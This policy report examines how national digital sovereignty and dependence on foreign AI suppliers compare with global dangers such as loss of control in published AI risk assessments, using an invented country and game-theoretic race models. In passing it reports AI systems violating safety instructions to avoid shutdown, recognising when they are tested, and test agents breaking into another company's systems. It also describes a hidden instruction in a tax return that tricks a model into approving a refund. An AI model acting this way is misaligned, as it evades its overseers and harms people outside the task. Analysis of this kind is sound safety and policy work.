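# Geopolitical power imbalance and national digital sovereignty in assessments of AI risk

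## Who controls AI, and what states mean by digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a state's effective control over the data, networks, hardware and software it depends on. The idea became politically important in the early 2010s, as governments came to rely on computer services from a few large foreign firms, and many governments now apply it to AI. AI sovereignty is the same control over an AI system's training data, the computing power that runs it, the model itself and the rules that govern its behaviour.

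Governments without such control worry about cyberattacks, foreign access to their records and infrastructure, and subordination to the countries that lead in AI. Researchers who assess AI risk often start instead with disasters that would affect every country, such as advanced AI systems escaping human control. Addressing both sets of concerns takes the same budgets and the same few officials who understand the technology, and a policy that eases one set can worsen the other. How much they conflict depends on what states mean by control and who has it now.

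### Control as a matter of degree

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) divides AI sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms. Data covers who owns, collects and curates the material that AI systems learn from and work on. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Control over models includes control over their updates, since a model that suits a country today may behave differently after it is revised. Norms are the languages, values and cultural priorities that a system reflects. Other lists differ slightly. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), includes talent but not norms.

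A country can be strong in one part of AI and weak in another. Singh and Sengupta judge that India has footholds in data, compute and norms but little autonomy in models. They also distinguish control over data from its location. Even if the law requires firms to store citizens' records inside the country, a foreign company may still manage and read them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to do about it and act). A ministry that owns a data centre but cannot run it without a foreign contractor has only legal sovereignty.

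None of this amounts to self-sufficiency, which no country has. The United States buys critical minerals for its chips abroad, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud providers. Singh and Sengupta therefore treat sovereignty as a continuum, and they put the argument into a small mathematical model. Each part gets a score between 0 and 1 that rises with spending, at a diminishing rate. The score for models has an extra term:

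M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is direct spending on models, a is how well the country turns money into capacity, D and C are its scores for data and compute, and θ is the strength of the link between them. Because D and C are multiplied, a country with even scores gains more than one with uneven scores and the same total. With θ at 0.4 (an illustrative value), a country scoring 0.5 on both gains 0.1 in model autonomy, while one scoring 0.9 on data and 0.1 on compute gains 0.036.

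The same model includes a term for openness to foreign technology. As openness grows, its benefits level off while its risks rise linearly. Under those assumptions, excluding foreign technology entirely is best only if even the first small step toward openness adds more risk than benefit. This result depends heavily on the linear risk assumption, which treats dependence as a steady burden, whereas many governments fear that a supplier will work well for years and then suddenly stop. Singh and Sengupta acknowledge that risk could instead rise at an increasing rate, and a country that expected this would want less openness.

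### One word, several policies

Governments can mean quite different things by "sovereignty". *The sovereignty trap* (2024), an essay from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traces the Chinese usage to a 2010 government white paper that called the internet key national infrastructure and placed it under the state's jurisdiction. "Cyber sovereignty" in this sense includes control over what citizens read and publish, because the Chinese authorities consider the spread of hostile opinion a security threat. In 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan brought this principle to the United Nations in a proposed code of conduct that made internet policy the sovereign right of states.

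European governments more often speak of "digital sovereignty", and they mainly want to limit the power of large American technology companies over European markets and data. Developing countries emphasize building a digital economy that serves their people, and doing more than supplying data and buying back finished models. In February 2024, the American chip designer Nvidia added a commercial version, defining "sovereign AI" as a country's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A government that buys Nvidia's chips to build this capacity may become more dependent on Nvidia even as it reduces its need for foreign models.

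A DFRLab essay warns that a democratic government that invokes sovereignty can lend respectability to censors who use the same term. That warning about rhetoric is fair, but the dependence is still real, and the essay grants that fears of the United States shutting down critical infrastructure have a basis.

### Where the capability is

Most countries start from a weak position. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives shares of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The General Assembly established the 40-member panel in 2025. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, includes a newer estimate from October 2026 that uses customs records to trace chips to their destination.

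| What the figure counts | United States | China | All others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, by location, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations |
| AI compute since 2022, by the country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each | Stanford HAI |

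The two rows on computing power measure different things, so the lower Chinese figure is not evidence that China's share fell. One row covers only very large installations that researchers know about, and the other covers chips wherever they went. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute, and if customs records miss some of them, China's true share is higher. A Hindi-language explainer from the news outlet ABP Live (2026) puts India's share at 1.6%, though the country has more than a sixth of the world's people.

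The location of an AI cluster is also a poor guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the cluster shares, cautions that customers elsewhere can reach many of these machines through cloud services. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a data centre inside a country's borders may well belong to one of them.

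The count of models also depends on the judgment of Epoch AI's staff, who select "notable" models for advances on the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. The United Nations panel cites the same Stanford survey but reports 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 13 from elsewhere. Epoch AI keeps adding models to the database, which may explain the difference. Neither count measures quality, so South Korea's five models do not show that it is a tenth as capable as the United States. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are a narrower and more important group, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all of them. A middle power is a state with some economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier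 developer.

Further up the supply chain, single firms dominate whole steps. According to the UN panel, three companies each hold 80% or more of the world market in their step:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips.
- Nvidia, in the United States, designs AI chips.

Stanford HAI gives Nvidia a lower figure, just over 60%, because it measures the company's share of total AI compute, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Such dominance gives a firm's home government leverage over foreign buyers, who will struggle to find another source if it imposes export controls (legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or services to foreigners). It also means that the United States, despite its lead, depends on factories in Taiwan.

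### How a state comes to harm

Kestria is an invented country of eight million people. Its hospitals use a foreign firm's AI model to summarise patients' records and rank referrals, and its tax office uses the same model to check returns. The model runs in a data centre that the firm owns outside the Kestrian capital.

Cyber vulnerability harms Kestria through flaws in software. An attacker who finds a flaw before the hospitals repair it can steal records or lock doctors out of them, and AI speeds up the search for flaws. The United Nations panel reports that in the spring of 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, provided they have staff to install repairs quickly, but Kestria's hospitals have few. A fraudster could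 also attack the model that reads Kestria's tax returns by hiding an instruction in a return that makes the model approve a false refund. The panel cites success rates of up to 84% for attacks on widely used AI coding tools. These risks exist even if the supplier has no ill will, and a model built in Kestria might be just as easy to break.

Foreign control of infrastructure can hurt Kestria even without an attack. The firm may update the model overnight and change how referrals are ranked without any Kestrian doctor having chosen the change. The firm's home government may demand data from it or order it to stop serving foreigners; in June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Kestria could ask for assured access, a commitment by the supplier firm or its government not to withdraw models or chips from a foreign customer.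 Or it could switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which its maker cannot recall. Patients' records could then stay on Kestrian machines, but the hospitals would take on security work that the foreign firm's engineers used to do, which could leave them more exposed to attackers.

Unequal bargaining power is harder to see, because it works without a breach or an outage. Suppose Kestria's parliament plans a tax on digital services, and the supplier's government hints that access to the model might become difficult. Ministers think of the hospitals and drop the tax. A record of incidents would not show this loss. The firm can also raise its price when the contract comes up for renewal, because switching systems would take years. A similar weakness affects international rule-making. The panel, citing the UN's trade and development body,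 counts 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

### Dangers that no border would stop

Long-term global safety is the prevention of AI harms that would affect all countries and might be irreversible. The danger that researchers in this field discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. This could happen with AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. For example, a developer might give an agent wide access to computers and money. The agent might then pursue its goal in ways nobody intended, and hide this or resist correction until it is too widely embedded to switch off.

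Parts of that path have appeared in laboratory experiments. The UN panel reports that AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Such behaviour in an experiment falls far short of a lasting loss of control, and much of the disagreement about the risk is over whether the behaviour will get worse or become easier to correct as models improve. The fear is greatest for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, because people might then be unable to regain control.

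An AI system can also do exactly what its user asks and still contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers call a risk catastrophic when it could kill a million people or more, or do comparable damage to societies, though thresholds vary between studies. Power concentration, in which firms, a small group of people or states accumulate economic, political or military power, also counts when it threatens to become permanent. When states hold that power, the global danger overlaps with the national one. If a leading country gained lasting control over all the others, Kestrians would call it the end of their sovereignty, and a researcher in global safety might call it a catastrophe.

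Owning a data centre would not protect Kestria's hospitals from an engineered disease or a runaway AI system that started in a laboratory on another continent. Its treasury also has to choose between a national computing centre and other uses of the money, such as years of repairs to hospital software or specialists who join other countries in testing frontier models. The policy choice is starker with an open-weight model, which would free Kestria from its supplier. The makers of such models cannot monitor their use or step in against misuse, and anyone else who downloads them gets the same freedom. These cases raise the question of which should yield when national control, protection from attack and long-term global safety compete for money, attention or policy.

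## How the main risk assessments classify these concerns

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. Its two editions, published about a year apart, differ greatly in how much they cover the concerns of dependent states.

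### What the International AI Safety Report dropped

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It placed cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Six chapters covered systemic risks, which arise when whole economies and societies adopt AI. Their subjects were labour markets, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

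Two of those six chapters directly concerned states that depend on others. The chapter on the research divide ran four pages and the one on market concentration five, compared with ten for loss of control. The concentration chapter also covered "single points of failure", meaning components whose breakdown stops everything that relies on them. If most of a country's hospitals and banks use the same foreign model, one flaw could disrupt all of them at once. No chapter covered foreign access to a government's records. The closest heading was privacy, but that is a right of individuals, and a ministry losing control of its tax files is a somewhat different problem.

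In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the three groups but only two systemic risks, labour markets and human autonomy. Autonomy here means people's ability to think and decide for themselves, not the independence of states. They dropped the chapters on the research divide, market concentration, bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. They acknowledge the narrower scope in a footnote, which gives the last four as examples of what the earlier edition covered but does not mention the research divide or market concentration. Of the three worries of states, only cyberattack still has a chapter.

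Bengio's foreword gives two reasons for focusing the new edition on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable there because so much is uncertain, and that a narrower report complements other work, including that of the UN scientific panel. The report traces this focus to the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park. The declaration singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier, but also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

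The 2026 edition still covers inequality between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They present this as a fact about adoption rather than as a risk.

One of the forewords comes closer to treating it as a risk. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to compute and data is essential. Vaishnaw also lists concentration of power among the challenges the edition reviews, although the table of contents has no entry for it. The foreword is too short to explain how access affects safety, but one reason is that a regulator without compute cannot test a large model itself and has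 to accept the developer's results.

### Dependence as a finding of the UN panel

The UN scientific panel took up much of what Bengio and colleagues left out. The General Assembly gave it a scientific, non-political mandate to produce reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. Its members serve in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The panel's preliminary report represents a broad consensus, so members do not have to agree with every point. A first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

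The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel's mandate to non-military matters, so its members cannot assess how a country might suffer from a rival's lead in military AI. For many governments, that would be the most serious form of subordination.

The United Nations panel presents concentration and dependence as findings in their own right. It says that with so few frontier developers, firms can charge high prices, and governments that rely on taxing wages may lose revenue if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital abroad. The panel also warns that concentrated AI capacity could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability.

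On dependence, the panel concludes that a country can use AI without having much control over it. If the models, cloud services and data come from abroad, the country may have little practical say over which standards and safeguards apply or how well the systems suit local conditions. Poor local fit can be dangerous. In one of the panel's examples, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

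The panel's most pointed phrase about power between states, the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support", appears in a passage on remedies. The panel argues there that wider access to compute and support for regional development would weaken this power by making lagging countries less dependent. It does not describe a case in which a state has used this power, or estimate how likely that is. Its evidence for concentration consists of figures on chips, models and market shares. The claim about coercion is a plausible inference from those figures, but it is much less well supported than the claim about concentration.

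The panel also reports that few governments could respond to a danger created elsewhere. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel finds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so safeguards may work less well outside the countries that build them. A developer that tested a model mainly in English could therefore release it with weaknesses that only users in other countries would encounter.

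### Supply chains and races between states

China is both a leading developer of AI and a target of American export controls, and its official framework accommodates both national and global dangers. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version in September 2025. Neither version is law, though the committee is preparing national standards to support the second.

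The 2024 version separates "inherent" risks, which come from the technology, from risks in its applications. The outline in law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists supply-chain security as an inherent risk, among the risks from AI systems, next to hidden backdoors and the security of computing infrastructure. A foreign ban on chip sales would fit most naturally under supply-chain security. It would then count as a technical weakness of AI systems, much like a defect in the code, even though the ban is a political decision.

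The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework keeps the overall structure and adds a group of "derivative" risks, the wider effects of using AI on a large scale. Examples include job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education and innovation, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' commentary, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the framework's aim as a safe and controllable AI ecosystem, governed through cooperation across borders and industries.

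The committee also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. Assessors grade an AI application by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. None of these criteria covers who controls the supply of chips or models. Two equally capable hospital systems would presumably get the same grade, even if a foreign government could switch off only one of them.

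The framework also covers global dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing Chinese concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. This suggests that a government can worry about its suppliers and about losing control of AI at the same time.

Chinese researchers complain more openly about foreign restrictions in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a study for the World Internet Conference led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, with a writing group drawn from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. The study argues that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less able and less willing to take part in global work on AI safety, so a restriction meant to protect one country weakens everyone's defence against shared dangers. This is plausible, since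 scientists cut off from advanced chips would have fewer means of testing advanced models, and their government might see less reason to share results. But the study offers little evidence that this has happened. The two sources it cites at this point are American policy papers on the spread of AI and on whether export rules harm American leadership.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks step by step from their source to the final harm. In the pathway for geopolitical risk, states race to develop AI, the race raises tension, and an incident sets off a war. The pathway is non-linear because feedback between rivals can turn even a minor incident into a very large result. Chin calls this a second-order risk because the damage comes from states' reactions to AI and not from anything an AI system does, so the remedies are mostly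 diplomatic.

Chin's model has no pathway for dependence, partly because its threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A small country dropping a tax under pressure falls far below that. Chin includes AI-enabled surveillance by governments but groups it with chemical and biological weapons, because both involve the deliberate use of a capable system.

Chin calls earlier categorisations of catastrophic risk "fairly subjective" and acknowledges some subjectivity in the new one. For example, Chin classes the harm from biological weapons as "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, and the harm from geopolitical conflict as "externalized". But most victims of an engineered epidemic would have had no connection with the AI model used to help make it.

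In Chin's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include dependence on foreign-controlled infrastructure, although European governments often speak of digital sovereignty. This is probably because the code addresses developers. A developer can test whether its model helps people build weapons, but it can do little about a country's lack of a developer of its own.

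### Harm, cause or limit on response

These lists differ partly because the same concern can play three roles, as the invented country of Kestria illustrates. Its hospitals and tax office run on a foreign firm's model. This dependence is a harm in itself when parliament gives up a tax it wanted. It causes other harms when one flaw in the shared model lets an attacker into every hospital. It also limits who can respond when a dangerous AI system appears abroad and Kestria has no engineers to examine it and no say in whether to shut it down.

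A concern's role affects how much it seems to matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that Kestria faces a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack costing $10 billion. Its expected loss is $200 million a year. If dependence raises the chance to 3%, the expected loss rises to $300 million. If dependence instead slows repairs and raises the cost to $15 billion, the expected loss is also $300 million. If it does both, the expected loss is $450 million, because the two effects multiply.

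An assessor whose list includes cyberattacks but not dependence will attribute the whole $450 million to cyberattacks, and dependence will look harmless. Another assessor might list both and attribute the additional $250 million to dependence, but must then subtract that amount from the cyberattack figure to avoid counting it twice. Neither calculation includes the lost tax, which is a separate harm.

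The table arranges the assessments by these roles. A dash means that neither national dependence nor rivalry between states has that role in the headings or findings described above.

| Assessment | Harm in itself | Cause of other harms | Limit on who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025 | Research divide; market concentration | Single points of failure | — |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | — | — | Access to compute and institutional readiness, in the Indian foreword |
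| United Nations panel, July 2026 | Loss of practical control; coercion through compute | Competition that lowers safety standards; reliance on foreign software | Most countries unable to assess frontier models |
| China's framework, 2024 version, as outlined by DLA Piper | — | Insecure supply chains | — |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2025 | — | Failures that spread between energy, transport and finance | Export controls that weaken cooperation |
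| Chin, September 2025 | — | Race between states that leads to war | — |

Some of these classifications are debatable. This report treats supply-chain security as a cause because the risks listed alongside it in the Chinese framework, such as backdoors, matter mainly for what they lead to. A Chinese official might consider losing access to chips a harm in itself.

Only the UN panel covers all three roles, and it does not separate them. In its passage on security, the panel warns that pure competition between companies and between countries could produce a race to the bottom, which makes rivalry a cause. The same passage describes the global South as more exposed because it relies on foreign software, which is a cause, and because it has limited capacity to contain damage, which is a limit on response. A finance minister deciding whether to fund domestic data centres or emergency teams would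 need to separate the two.

### Whether a narrow scope is neutral

There is a good case for the narrow scope of Bengio and colleagues' report. Loss of control over advanced AI has no real precedent, and the evidence on it changes within months. A team that also had to cover copyright and water use would have less time to study loss of control. Other bodies were also already studying market concentration, and the UN panel took its market-share figures from one of them, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

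The division of labour between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel has partly worked. The report's February 2026 edition left out concentration and the research divide. The panel covered both five months later, and repeatedly cited that edition on frontier risks. Some gaps remain. The panel is not allowed to examine military AI, and neither edition of the report has a chapter on it.

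Division of labour is also a better reason for leaving out dependence as a harm in itself than for leaving out its other roles. The number of hospitals exposed to the same flaw, and whether anyone outside two countries can test a dangerous model, affect how likely a frontier accident is and how much damage it does. A report on frontier risks therefore has reason to study both, whatever the UN panel covers.

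The word "frontier" is also not enough to decide what belongs in the report. Bengio and colleagues kept labour markets, where the effects depend heavily on employers and institutions as well as on what the newest models can do. A country that loses access to a frontier model suffers because that model can do things others cannot, so this also looks like a frontier risk. The harm may come from a government's decision rather than from the model, but cyberattacks also begin with someone's decision, and the report has a chapter on them. Where to draw the boundary was a matter of judgment, though the choice may still be sensible.

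Critics of risk assessment have argued that the power to define risks is unevenly spread. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out that assessments rely heavily on experts from the global North, who may miss problems outside their experience. They instead examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles, and sorted these into six categories. Societal risks received the most coverage, while existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones.

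This is evidence that the order of priorities depends on who is asked. It does not show that experts underrate dependence, because "societal risks" is a broad category, newspapers cover events more than slow changes, and English-language outlets may not reflect what most people in many of these countries read. The low ranking of existential risk in the news is also weak evidence about its probability, since editors mostly report things that have already happened.

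The criticism partly applies to the International AI Safety Report. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback. Nearly all the institutions listed by the report's writers are in Europe or North America. Different experts cannot fully explain the gap between the two reports, because some people worked on both. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany advised on the 2026 edition and also sit on the UN panel. These three put their names to a much longer list of concerns when working under a different mandate.

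Bengio and colleagues chose a field where they thought careful analysis would add most. That choice reflects their view of the size of the risks only indirectly, so the missing chapters do not show that they considered dependence minor. The UN panel judged the risks more directly. Its members did not try to cover every risk and chose "some of the most pressing ones", including dependence. They did not say whether dependence should rank above or below loss of control.

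## The view that dangers shared by all countries come first

Some researchers, campaigners and politicians rank loss of control, and misuse that could cause mass deaths, above dependence. These dangers may be impossible to undo, and they would cross borders to reach a country however many data centres it owned.

### Why national control would not be enough

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), found that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The break-in affected a company outside the test, and the panel warned that a local failure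 could also spread across national borders.

Digital sovereignty offers little defence against a runaway AI system or an engineered disease that starts abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that better defences could solve this problem. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the better tools first. The remaining option is to prevent such dangers where they start, which for frontier models is usually the United States or China.

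The argument from irreversibility depends on what counts as losing control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and treats the difference between the two as critical. Governments can still respond if regaining control is only costly, but if it is impossible, the result is permanent, though it need not be extinction. Dependence on a foreign supplier is usually costly to reverse rather than impossible. Kestria, for example, could change its hospitals' supplier over several years and bring back the tax it dropped.

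Scher and colleagues apply the same test to other global dangers and rank loss of control above misuse as well. They think humanity could probably survive AI-enabled wars, cyberattacks and mass unemployment, but not systems capable of permanently disempowering it.

Irreversibility only partly separates global from national concerns. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists three kinds of catastrophic risk: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. Concentration of power would be as irreversible as loss of control if one state's dominance became permanent. The argument for putting irreversible dangers first works best against concerns about ordinary dependence, which a country can reverse with some sacrifice.

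### Who holds the view

The best-known text is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, released in October 2025. Hardin (2026) quotes the one-sentence statement in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense"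 but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

People can sign the call for a ban on superintelligence without ranking the dangers. The preamble, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, mentions lost freedom and national security risks as well as extinction, so someone could sign mainly because they fear the company or country that would own a superintelligence.

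Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence, because such a system could overpower any government's security forces. On this view, export controls miss the main danger, which is a system that no one controls, because they determine only who can use a model.

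Scientists from rival countries have agreed on a narrower point, that only coalitions of companies or countries can deal with many of AI's risks to society. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, contributed to this consensus on safety research, reached in Singapore in May 2026. They also argued that competitors lose little by sharing some safety research, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on air safety. The consensus supports the claim that the dangers are shared, but it does not put loss of control above everything else. Its priorities also include child sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health.

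On 21 September 2026, political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 signatories want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an exploration of a new international institution that could convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

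### Why each state hesitates to stop

Kestria's government could accept all of this and still spend its money on hospital software, because its contribution to global safety would make very little difference. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each state bears the full burden of its restraint but receives only a share of the benefit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 countries of equal size each run a risky AI project. Stopping a project costs its owner $10 billion and spares the world $100 billion in expected harm, spread evenly across the countries. A country that stops alone pays $10 billion to avoid $5 billion in harm to itself. If all 20 stop, each pays $10 billion and avoids $100 billion in harm. Every country would therefore like the others to stop, but none wants to stop first.

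Company leaders describe their position in similar terms. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Hunt adds that governments are competing for investment from the same companies. Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders replied that this was not enough and asked for a treaty between the United States and China.

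Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The problem in the invented example would disappear if each project threatened more than $200 billion in harm. A country's own share would then exceed $10 billion, so it would gain by stopping even if no other country did. Whether this applies to superintelligence depends on how large the danger is.

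### When racing stops being the best choice

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study this question using a game between two states. Each state chooses to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing means halting temporarily to make development as safe as possible, after which one of the two states still wins.

A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer harm of size C. C is the key variable and is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so at C = 2 a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

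A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. A winner that paused has none. A state's expected payoff is

U = p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here p is the state's chance of winning, s is its chance of keeping control if it wins, and r is the rival's chance of keeping control if the rival wins. Both s and r are 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for one that pauses.

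A state that races while its rival pauses also improves its odds of winning, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With σ at 0.2 and two equal rivals, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 68%. The table applies the formula to this case with W = 1, and each number is one state's expected payoff.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival pauses | Race while rival races | Pause while rival races | Best choice |
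|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.02 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When C is 0.5, both states race and get 0.35 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. At C = 0.76, racing stops being the best reply to a rival that pauses. Between 0.76 and 2.16, either a joint pause or a joint race can last, depending on whether each state trusts the other to stop. Above 2.16, pausing is best even against a rival that races.

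These thresholds are low. A government that expected loss of control to lead to extinction would presumably put C far above 2.16. If two equal rivals both expected this and accepted the 15% figure, the model implies that neither would race.

A pause is harder to reach when the rivals are unequal. If one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause once C passes 0.70, whatever its rival does. The weaker state will keep racing until C reaches 1.57, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

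### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that a joint pause keeps the prize available. The pause is worth 0.50 to each state because each still has an even chance of a safe win later. A halt lasting decades might be worth much less to an ambitious government. If it were worth 0.3, racing against a pausing rival would remain the better choice until C reached about 2.7.

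The model also lets a state gain speed only by giving up safety, an assumption that many people who favour racing would reject. If leaders believed they could get the same increase in speed with a 1% risk of catastrophe, C would have to exceed about 25 before they would join a pause.

W reflects the fear of subordination. If losing the race still left a state with 0.3, one threshold would fall from 0.76 to 0.23 and the other from 2.16 to 1.22. Protecting the loser's independence would therefore make restraint easier, so people who put global dangers first have a reason to care about the balance of power between states.

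Greater confidence that superintelligence is achievable has the opposite effect. If σ falls by half, to 0.1, the thresholds rise to 1.6 and 8.9. Rapid progress could therefore make governments both more afraid of the technology and more tempted to race for it.

Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their model simplifies by having each state choose once, act as a single decision-maker and agree with the others on the size of C. They expect that adding more players would make a pause harder to sustain. States also act on how large they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024, as evidence that this perceived size is growing. Two of the paper's contributors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

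More recent signs are mixed. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the support for stronger controls at the General Assembly in September 2026, but at the same meeting President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

### Whether weaker states would pay for a risk others created

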